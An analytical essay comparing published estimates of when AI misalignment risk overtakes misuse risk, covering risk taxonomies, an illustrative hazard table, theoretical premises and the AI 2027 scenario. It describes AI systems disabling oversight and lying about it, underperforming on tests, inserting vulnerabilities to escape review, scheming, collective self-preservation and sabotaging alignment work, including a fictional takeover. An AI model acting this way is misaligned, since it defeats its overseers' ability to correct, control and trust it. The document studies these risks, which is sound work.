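# When AI misalignment risk is expected to overtake misuse risk: the published estimates compared

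## What it means for one AI risk to overtake another

Researchers who study how AI could cause a catastrophe usually distinguish misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, from misalignment, in which the system itself acts against its builders' intentions. Many writers expect misuse to be the larger danger at first, since even a fairly limited system can help someone who already wants to do damage. They expect misalignment to become the larger danger later, once AI systems can do catastrophic harm without anyone directing them to. The crossing point is the date, or the level of AI capability, at which estimated misalignment risk first exceeds estimated misuse risk.

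When misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk matters to governments and AI companies because the two risks call for different work. Keeping dangerous abilities away from hostile users does little to keep a system honest with its own developers. But two forecasters can agree on every probability and still put the crossing point years apart, because they classify catastrophes differently or measure different things.

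### Which actor has bad intent

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because they think defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad AI systems.

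In their scheme, misuse means that a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. One of their examples is a system that writes software and is rewarded in training when its changes go live. It learns to aim at getting changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. Once the developers come to trust it and loosen their oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it release code without review.

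Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, counting an AI system as knowing if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake. Mistakes and structural risks are both separate categories from misalignment. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

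Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, off the company's computers. Shah and colleagues would apply both sets of defences, which is sensible for a developer, but a forecaster comparing the two risks still has to assign the case to one of them or count it twice. Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), based on research he did at OpenAI, went further and asked whether the field should drop the distinction, which would leave no crossing point to forecast.

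*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment differently, as AI systems pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions". Read literally, this includes a system that does exactly what a malicious developer wanted, but elsewhere the paper describes misalignment as happening despite good human intentions. DeepMind's definition is easier to apply because it depends only on whose intent the system went against.

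"Loss of control" refers to an outcome, whatever its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition and adds that such scenarios range from accidental to intentional. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a person could also direct a system to escape control, whether out of malice or from a belief that people ought to have less control over AI. Shah and colleagues therefore classify deliberate loss of control as misuse and unintended loss of control as misalignment. They classify gradual loss of control, in which society relies more and more on AI until people no longer really decide anything, as a structural risk. An estimate of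 loss of control therefore can't be used as an estimate of misalignment without some assumption about how much the other causes contribute.

### Where to file a human power grab

A human power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate power, is the hardest case to classify. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, but AI systems that replaced those people and obeyed one leader would remove that need. A chief executive could also order an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems.

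Researchers and AI developers classify the use of AI to seize power in different ways. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, treats it as a form of misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists "misuse for seizing power" separately from "misuse for destruction" and thinks it deserves more worry, "likely substantially more so". Grey and Segerie put the concentration of power under systemic risks, which are closer to DeepMind's structural risks. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind say that their own categories are not exhaustive, and a coup staged by the chief executive of an AI company using its AI system seems to fit none of them. It is not misuse, because nobody acted against the developer's intent, and it is not misalignment, because the AI system obeyed. It is not a structural risk either, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. The coup could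 count as misuse if the developer is taken to be the company rather than its chief executive.

Counting power grabs as misuse raises estimated misuse risk late, just when misalignment might otherwise overtake it. The coups Forethought describes need AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and a misaligned system would need much the same abilities to take over by itself.

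How much including power grabs raises the misuse curve depends on how likely such coups are. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post presenting the Forethought report, call the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover". If that means the two are equally likely in any year, then misuse risk including power grabs equals misalignment risk plus the risk from terrorists and hackers, so misalignment can never overtake it. Counting power grabs as misuse would then eliminate the crossing without changing the probability of any catastrophe. It is safest to give power grabs their own curve and to note where an author has counted them as misuse.

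Some cases would still involve both misuse and misalignment. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup using AI systems that are secretly misaligned, and hold power for a while before the systems seize it for themselves.

### What the two curves measure

Once the categories are fixed, there is still the question of what to plot. Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it has happened by a given date. If the yearly hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the cumulative risk after n years is

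1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

When the hazards are small, the cumulative risk is close to their sum. Amodei's view of biological attacks shows why it matters whether an estimate gives the hazard or the cumulative risk. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

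Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. Grey and Segerie separate catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its potential. If a misalignment catastrophe is more likely to be existential than a misuse catastrophe, misalignment can carry more expected harm even while it is less likely than misuse.

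The numbers in the following table are invented and do not come from any forecaster. They are based on the assumption that a misalignment catastrophe would be five times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Expected harm is given per year, in hundredths of the harm from one misuse catastrophe. Bold marks the first year in which misalignment is ahead.

| Year | Misuse hazard | Misalignment hazard | Misuse, cumulative | Misalignment, cumulative | Misuse, expected harm | Misalignment, expected harm |
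|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 2.0 | **2.5** |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.0% | **2.5%** | 8.2% | 4.2% | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 11.9% | **12.7%** | 2.0 | 25.0 |

Misalignment overtakes misuse in expected harm in year 3, in hazard in year 5, and in cumulative risk in year 7. Cumulative risk crosses last because misuse has built up a lead of about four and a half percentage points by the end of year 4, which takes until year 7 to close.

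Two of these results are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The cumulative crossing depends on when the counting starts. A forecaster who starts in year 5 leaves out the years in which misuse built its lead, and so finds misalignment ahead immediately. The crossing in expected harm depends on the factor of five. Comparing a disaster that strikes a tenth of humanity with one that strikes everybody gives a factor of ten, even without counting future generations. Any factor above ten puts misalignment ahead from year 1, so no crossing occurs. Power grabs also complicate the expected-harm comparison, since Grey and Segerie count a stable, unremovable totalitarian regime as an existential outcome. Classifying power grabs as misuse therefore raises both the probability of misuse and its average severity.

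### Safeguards and the horizontal axis

Unmitigated risk is the risk if developers take no special measures against it, and residual risk is what remains after their safeguards. Amodei judges that models are nearing the point where, "without safeguards", they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology training through making a bioweapon. That judgement concerns unmitigated risk. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that detect and block output that would help with this, so the residual risk from its own models is lower.

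Safeguards may reduce one risk more than the other. If the table shows risk without safeguards, and safeguards prevent 80% of misuse catastrophes but only 50% of misalignment catastrophes, the two hazards cross in year 4. If those percentages are swapped, the misalignment hazard does not equal the misuse hazard until year 7.

The two curves are probably not independent either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. If they are right, progress on alignment can delay the crossing both by lowering misalignment risk and by raising misuse risk.

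Estimates of residual risk also depend on whether they cover one company or the whole world. Shah and colleagues warn that if one developer protects its models and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. One company's residual misuse risk may therefore be tiny while the world's stays close to the unmitigated level. Amodei notes that not every company has installed classifiers like Anthropic's, which account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

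The remaining choice is the horizontal axis, which is calendar time for some authors and AI capability for others. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* uses capability. It argues, among other things, that systems with stronger reasoning that people cannot inspect are more likely to become egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Converting a capability level into a year requires a separate forecast of AI progress. Capability also seems to be a better measure for misalignment risk than for misuse risk, because misuse risk could keep rising for years after AI progress stopped, as more people gained access to existing systems and learned how to use them.

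### Stated and inferred crossing points

None of the works discussed above gives a date when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. Shah and colleagues don't name a capability level at which the various risks emerge either, because different harms depend on different capabilities. As an illustration, they consider AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and find that it would already pose severe risks of both kinds. Grey and Segerie draw curves of risk rising with capability, but call them illustrative and attach no forecast to them.

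Some authors state a crossing outright, giving its date or capability level. More often, an author states only an order, for instance that catastrophic misuse becomes possible before catastrophic misalignment does. That is some evidence that a crossing lies ahead, but it doesn't give a date or guarantee that one will happen, since the danger that arrives second may stay smaller. Other authors estimate the curve for only one of the risks, as Redwood Research does for misalignment. A crossing can then only be inferred by comparing that curve with someone else's estimate of misuse, and the inference should be attributed to whoever makes the comparison, not to either author.

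An inferred crossing is more reliable the more closely the misalignment and misuse estimates match. Both should use the same threshold for catastrophe, the same assumption about safeguards, the same treatment of power grabs and the same measure. Mismatches are easy to make because one author may give the chance of disaster in a particular year and another the chance by some distant date. In the invented table, comparing the yearly hazard of misalignment with the cumulative risk of misuse gives 5.0% and 11.9% in year 7, and misalignment never catches up with misuse.

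## Theoretical arguments about which risk comes first

The usual case for expecting misuse before misalignment compares how much the AI system has to contribute to a catastrophe. A terrorist who wants to start a pandemic already has the goal and some sort of plan, and may need AI only for the biology. A misaligned system has nobody to give it the goal or the plan, and it also has to keep its developer from noticing and correcting it. Writers seldom spell the argument out in full, but it seems to need five premises:

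1. Some people want to cause a catastrophe and can plan one, but lack the skill to carry it out.
2. AI systems can supply the missing skill.
3. They will supply it when asked, despite their developers' safeguards.
4. A misaligned system has to supply the goal, the plan, the skill, concealment and the means to resist correction.
5. AI systems acquire those extra abilities later than the skills that malicious people lack.

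If all five premises are true, catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of capability than catastrophic misalignment. The premises are empirical, except that premise 4 is partly a matter of definition, because a system that got its harmful goal from a malicious user would count as misuse.

The argument covers only which risk begins first. Neither its supporters nor its critics say when misalignment risk would overtake misuse risk, so any timing drawn from the argument is an inference.

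### What a malicious person still lacks

Premise 1 gets some support from history. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. So some groups have the motive but lack something else, which AI may not be able to provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex laboratory procedures are still significant obstacles for a novice trying to build a biological or chemical weapon.

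The evidence from biology on premise 2 is stronger for models' knowledge than for the practical help they give. One recent model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two experiments from 2024 in which people using a language model did not plan significantly more viable biological attacks than people using only the internet. But the models tested are long out of date, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their systems would help novices make weapons.

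The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, while people made only the critical decisions.

Premise 3 seems to hold for now. A 2025 competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Developers also have no effective way to safeguard models whose weights anyone can download, and attackers get these models after some delay.

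The intrusion reported in 2025 supports the argument's conclusion more than its reasoning, because the attacker supplied much less than a full plan. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* described frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly capable of carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. A system that can do this has much of the capability a misaligned system would need to cause harm. Misuse therefore probably has a shorter head start in cyber than in biology, where a human attacker can rent a laboratory and do the physical work.

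### What a misaligned system would need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for an AI system to break out of human control. It must have the abilities to do so, be inclined to use them, and work in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Premises 4 and 5 are mostly about the abilities, which they assume will arrive together and late.

Some misaligned behaviors appeared early. When researchers told models in a laboratory to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it when confronted. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

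AI agents' endurance and resistance to shutdown have lagged behind. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that agents still lost track of long tasks, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. It also noted that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it more than triples each year, so findings like these go out of date quickly. Six months later the *Singapore Consensus* pointed to agents that earned cryptocurrency to pay for their running costs. It still called current abilities insufficient for a loss of control, but cited the February report for that judgement.

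A misaligned system would also have to do less alone than premise 4 implies. Shevlane and colleagues note that a system can get missing skills from other people, such as crowdworkers, or from other AI systems. Its developer may also have already given it the access it would otherwise have to gain itself, such as permission for a coding agent to change its company's software. Deploying systems with broad access brings forward the onset of misalignment risk, and probably also the point at which it overtakes misuse risk.

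Premise 5 is also harder to test than premise 2. To measure misuse risk, testers have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a misaligned system might perform far better than any tester can get it to, or might deliberately underperform. Tests can reveal misalignment when a system behaves badly, but good behaviour is not robust evidence of alignment. If misalignment risk looks small partly because the tests miss it, it will overtake misuse risk earlier than the measurements indicate.

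### How bad the catastrophe has to be

How much earlier misuse risk arrives than misalignment risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, argues that people will use systems just short of AGI for deliberate harm well before AGI can do harm through misalignment. Its example is Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator that people quickly used to make pornography and pictures of celebrities, both of which a rival product had blocked. The example shows how fast people take up forbidden uses, but these uses are far less serious than mass murder.

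The essay also disputes a 15% estimate, from the philanthropic Future Fund, of the chance that loss of control leads to existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Its author thinks the figure makes sense only for a world that has already survived misuse, which gives

P(misalignment catastrophe) = P(surviving misuse) × P(misalignment catastrophe, given survival).

In a comment below the essay, its author put the overall misalignment risk "well below 5%". The chance that misuse strikes first can't explain such a drop by itself, because misuse would need a two-in-three chance of ending civilisation, or at least of preventing AGI, to bring 15% down to 5%. The author also expected work against misuse to make alignment easier or to slow AI research. An early misuse catastrophe on that scale would reduce the cumulative misalignment risk, but not the risk in each year that humanity reaches.

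One commenter replied that misuse would have to threaten humanity's survival to have this effect, and doubted that anyone could misuse a system short of superintelligence that badly. Another answered that somebody will tell every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and that this must succeed at least slightly sooner than an innocent instruction goes wrong. The first commenter thought the gap would be very small, which seems right. Misuse may be years ahead of misalignment as a cause of attacks that kill thousands. But an AI powerful enough for someone to cause extinction with it would be about as dangerous if it were misaligned, so misalignment could overtake misuse as an extinction risk almost immediately.

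Misuse risk may also rise more than once. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin sorts eight weapons technologies by when AI might enhance them. Bioweapons and cyberattacks come first. Autonomous drones, automated strategic command and faster weapons research follow, and advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons come last. Each group could push misuse risk back above misalignment risk, so misalignment could overtake misuse repeatedly. But Martin gives no dates. The paper also counts any existential catastrophe caused by human decisions as misuse, including wars between states that DeepMind's definition would exclude.

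### When an agent does everything after the first step

Ngo disputes the idea that the attacker supplies the plan. People currently use AI as a tool, but misusing an AI agent will mean telling it to act on its own. He argues that the agent will then behave much as a misaligned one would, and that the two cases will differ only in who started it.

He thinks the technical work also overlaps. Developers who monitor AI behaviour need many of the same tools to monitor users. Detecting a model that will later turn against its developers resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the model. And a message from one AI system that makes another misbehave is much like a jailbreak written by a person.

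Ngo argues that for policy, it matters more who the actor is than whether the case is misuse or misalignment. Worry about terrorists making bioweapons is a reason to restrict downloadable models. But states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have advanced AI whatever the rules on downloads, so worry about states might favour open models that help with defence. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, leaving open which of them is in charge.

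Without a defined crossing point, one could still forecast when large coalitions will become more dangerous than small ones, but that would differ from forecasting when misalignment risk will overtake misuse risk.

The best reply is that the two dangers need different defences, which is the basis for Shah and colleagues' categories. Vetting customers, for example, can keep a model away from terrorists, but a misaligned model is dangerous even if every customer is honest. The source of the harmful goal also affects timing, because people who would give a murderous order already exist, whereas nobody knows how often training will produce a system that forms such a goal by itself. There is therefore still a point at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk, but it probably comes earlier, because misuse and misalignment require nearly the same abilities as the person contributes less, so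 misuse no longer becomes possible much sooner.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues instead that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain, and that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this well. A company that rushes out a system it has reason to distrust could fairly be described as taking this kind of risk. But DeepMind's definitions still count the case as misalignment if the system knowingly acts against the company's intent, however reckless the company was.

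### Misalignment in training, misuse in deployment

Clare (2024), in *My model of how different AI risks fit together*, puts misalignment first in a model that follows an AI system through three stages. Misalignment arises in training, when the system may learn goals that its developers did not intend. Misuse arises in deployment, when people can use the system. Systemic risks arise in diffusion, as companies, governments and armies delegate so much to AI that people can no longer understand or control what happens. Competitive pressure makes all three risks worse.

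Clare's model describes the stages in the life of one AI system, so it is not a forecast, though it can be mistaken for one. The risk curves add up every system in the world, and an old system can be helping criminals while its successor is still in training. Clare writes that the risks "almost certainly won't arrive in sequence", and that catastrophic misuse could come first if less powerful systems are good enough for people with bad aims.

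Even so, the model suggests that the balance could shift back and forth with each generation of AI systems. While a company uses a new system only in-house, outsiders can't misuse it unless they steal it, so most of the risk it adds comes from misalignment. Releasing the system then adds misuse risk. If companies kept their strongest systems in-house for longer, misalignment would make up more of the total risk and would overtake misuse earlier.

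However, misuse can also happen before a system is released. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system's designers could use it for their own ends, although many such cases would be human power grabs. An attacker might also tamper with training to give a system hidden objectives. Researchers have shown that this is possible for simple objectives, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody has established whether it would work in practice.

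### When alignment helps attackers

Premise 3 requires the AI system to obey, but a system that disregards its developer may well disregard a terrorist too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this point for AGI, which they define as AI much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI would plausibly seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal, and could disempower humanity, while an aligned one would give that power to whoever it obeys. They think catastrophic misuse would be "extremely hard" without any alignment, because systems need alignment techniques to be predictable and useful.

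Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and representation engineering inserts internal representations of qualities such as honesty. Both techniques give people finer control over what a model does, and anyone with enough access can also use them for harmful purposes. Companies also use feedback to make models refuse harmful requests, but a little further training can undo this.

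A toy model shows what the tradeoff does to the crossing point. Let *a* be the chance that the leading systems obey their operators in a given year, *m* the chance of a misuse catastrophe if they do, and *c* the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if they don't. Then

misuse hazard = *a* × *m*

misalignment hazard = (1 − *a*) × *c*

and misalignment is ahead whenever *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *m*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that *m* is 2% and *c* is 10%, which puts the threshold at about 83%. With *a* at 90%, misuse leads by 1.8% to 1.0%. With *a* at 80%, misalignment leads by 2.0% to 1.6%. Better alignment therefore delays the crossing, and a new kind of system that existing techniques handle badly could bring it on, until further alignment work reversed it. If greater capability raised *c* to 30% and left *m* alone, the threshold would be about 94%, and alignment would have to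 keep improving just to delay the crossing.

The toy model treats alignment as all or nothing, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment could make a single catastrophic misuse possible while barely reducing the risk of takeover. Both risks would then be high, and it would be hard to tell from progress in alignment which was higher.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, answers Inchul Yum's earlier version of the tradeoff argument, which concluded that alignment probably makes the world less safe. He objects that the right comparison is with a world in which AI advances without alignment. Much of the misuse on Yum's list, such as surveillance, would happen there too, and that world would also face the misalignment catastrophes that alignment prevents. This answers Yum's conclusion well, but Kirk-Giannini accepts that alignment may increase some misuse, including the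 development of bioweapons. Alignment would therefore still delay the point at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk, but by less than Yum's list suggests.

*Alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might even reduce misuse, if the most capable models had irremovable safeguards against harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. They doubt that developers will build one, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers also want AI systems that accept correction, and a malicious operator could use that openness to make the system help with a massacre.

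They are more hopeful about measures outside the technology, such as slowing the race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments before release, which could lower both risks. But they think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. If so, good governance would reduce misuse risk more than misalignment risk, and misalignment would overtake misuse earlier even though the world had become safer.

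## Scenario forecasts

A scenario forecast describes one possible future as a dated story. Writing one means deciding what happens in which month, including how long misuse stays ahead of misalignment, which the theoretical arguments leave open. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains a series of systems named Agent-0 to Agent-5 and uses them to speed up its own research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group set up by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

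AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down. The scenario gives no probability for misuse or misalignment, and no date when one risk overtakes the other. Readers can only infer a crossing point from its descriptions of each AI system's abilities, its goals and who can use it.

### When each system becomes dangerous

The last column of the table gives the AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI help than without it.

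| Date in the story | What people could do with the AI | What the AI could do by itself, and whether it would | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 hacks well and could give terrorists substantial help in designing bioweapons. OpenBrain assures the government that it will refuse. | Agent-1 flatters its researchers and hides failures in a few staged tests. | – |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1. A rival model with downloadable weights matches the weaker Agent-0. | Agent-1 still fails at simple long tasks. | 1.5 |
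| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. | Agent-2 might manage to escape, copy itself and hide, but it is mostly aligned. | 3 |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. China steals its weights. | No change. | 3 |
| March–April 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house too, and gives misuse less attention. | Agent-3 deceives people to earn rewards but does not plot against the company. | 4 |
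| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. After an outside tester trains it further on public data, it is alarmingly good at instructing amateurs in bioweapon design. | No change. | 10 |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 in-house. | Agent-4 schemes against the company and also runs its cybersecurity. | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI can help someone make a bioweapon from late 2025, but no system turns against its developer, OpenBrain, until September 2027, so the misuse threat appears a little under two years earlier. AI gains the ability to survive independently in January 2027. For the next eight months, OpenBrain has systems that could perhaps escape but show no consistent tendency to do so.

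AI 2027 calls Agent-4 "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it understands that its aims differ from the company's and is willing to scheme for them. The scenario also calls Agent-3 misaligned. DeepMind's definition probably covers Agent-3 too, because, according to AI 2027, it arguably already knowingly disregards its developers' intent when that earns more reward. But Agent-3 mostly just makes research results look better than they are and tells people what they want to hear.

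Agent-4 turns hostile because of how OpenBrain trains it. The training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and only slightly rewards honesty. Outside a few areas where people can check the answers, it can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 therefore develops the drives that help it score well, such as gaining knowledge and power. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself, much as a human organisation does. It holds back on alignment research that might expose it, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

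In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-3 discovers that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, which suggests they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is not conclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

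### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys it internally in November 2027. Agent-5 then wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control. During 2028 the American and Chinese armed forces hand more and more to their AI systems. In 2029 the two sides' systems agree on a shared successor, and people mistake the agreement for a peace deal. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

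In the scenario, no terrorist ever carries out the kind of attack people feared in 2025, and by late 2027 the public has stopped worrying about AI-enabled bioweapons because none has appeared. When OpenBrain releases Agent-5 in 2028, it publishes a safety case showing that the system would always refuse malicious requests, and this one is true there. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about misaligned systems and misuse.

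The slowdown ending begins with the opposite 6–4 vote. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share memories, questions them separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot unnoticed. The change slows research, since Safer-1 multiplies research speed by 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. By January 2028 the researchers have used what they learned from Safer-1 to build an aligned system, Safer-2, and in April 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4.

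In this ending misuse becomes a worry again, though no longer mainly by terrorists. In February 2028 testers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers a plan for making mirror life, an organism built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. By then only a small group of executives and officials has access to the best systems, and some of them have been fantasising about taking over the world since November 2027. The group settles on a shared power structure in which each member can see how the others use the AI. In 2029 a tiny circle still controls it.

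### Where misalignment overtakes misuse

Misalignment risk probably overtakes misuse risk in the last four months of 2027, if risk is measured as the hazard that remains with safeguards in place. Misuse hazard is low by then because Agent-3-mini resists attempts to get around its safeguards as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers. Agent-4 meets all three of the *International AI Safety Report*'s conditions for breaking out of human control, which are ability, inclination and opportunity, whereas Agent-2 had only the ability.

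The date depends on which event counts as the catastrophe. In the scenario, people irreversibly lose control around the end of 2027, and the deaths come in mid-2030. Dating the catastrophe by the deaths would be misleading, because by then people have had no say in the outcome for more than two years.

Without safeguards, the order is less clear. In July 2027, the government in the story believes that terrorists who obtained Agent-3-mini's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. If so, unmitigated misuse risk would be very high before Agent-4 exists, and nothing in the story shows whether Agent-4 raises misalignment risk above it.

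In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, misalignment risk might overtake misuse risk and then fall below it again. Misalignment risk at OpenBrain drops sharply once Safer-2 arrives in January 2028, while the danger of a human power grab continues. If power grabs count as misuse, misuse could become the larger risk again within a few months. But China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned in July 2028, when it secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Misalignment may therefore remain the larger risk for the world as a whole.

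Four assumptions do most to fix the crossing in late 2027:

- **AI automates AI research.** If the multipliers in the story hold steady between the dates the authors give, with 25 in August, the first eight months of 2027 contain about 63 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Without automation, Agent-4 might be years away rather than months.
- **Takeoff is fast.** In the story AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within one year. The authors think this could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower.
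- **Terrorists can't get the weights.** OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems in-house, and the only successful thief is a state. But a downloadable model had matched Agent-0 by early 2026. If another one matched Agent-1 during 2026 or 2027, anybody could remove its safeguards, and misuse might stay ahead for longer.
- **People can't read the AI's reasoning.** From Agent-3 onwards the systems think in strings of numbers that their developers can't interpret. The authors write that if AI still reasons in mostly faithful English when it automates research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic.

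The assumption about terrorists looks the weakest. Several companies in the story are only three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and any one of them could release a dangerous model's weights.

### How the authors have moved their dates

*AI 2027* is set in the year its authors considered the single most likely for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), a post by one of the five authors, suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder, which the story reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

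Their forecast dates then moved later before moving earlier again. In July 2025 they pushed their median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the scenario with actual events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

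By then the group was forecasting a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

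Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

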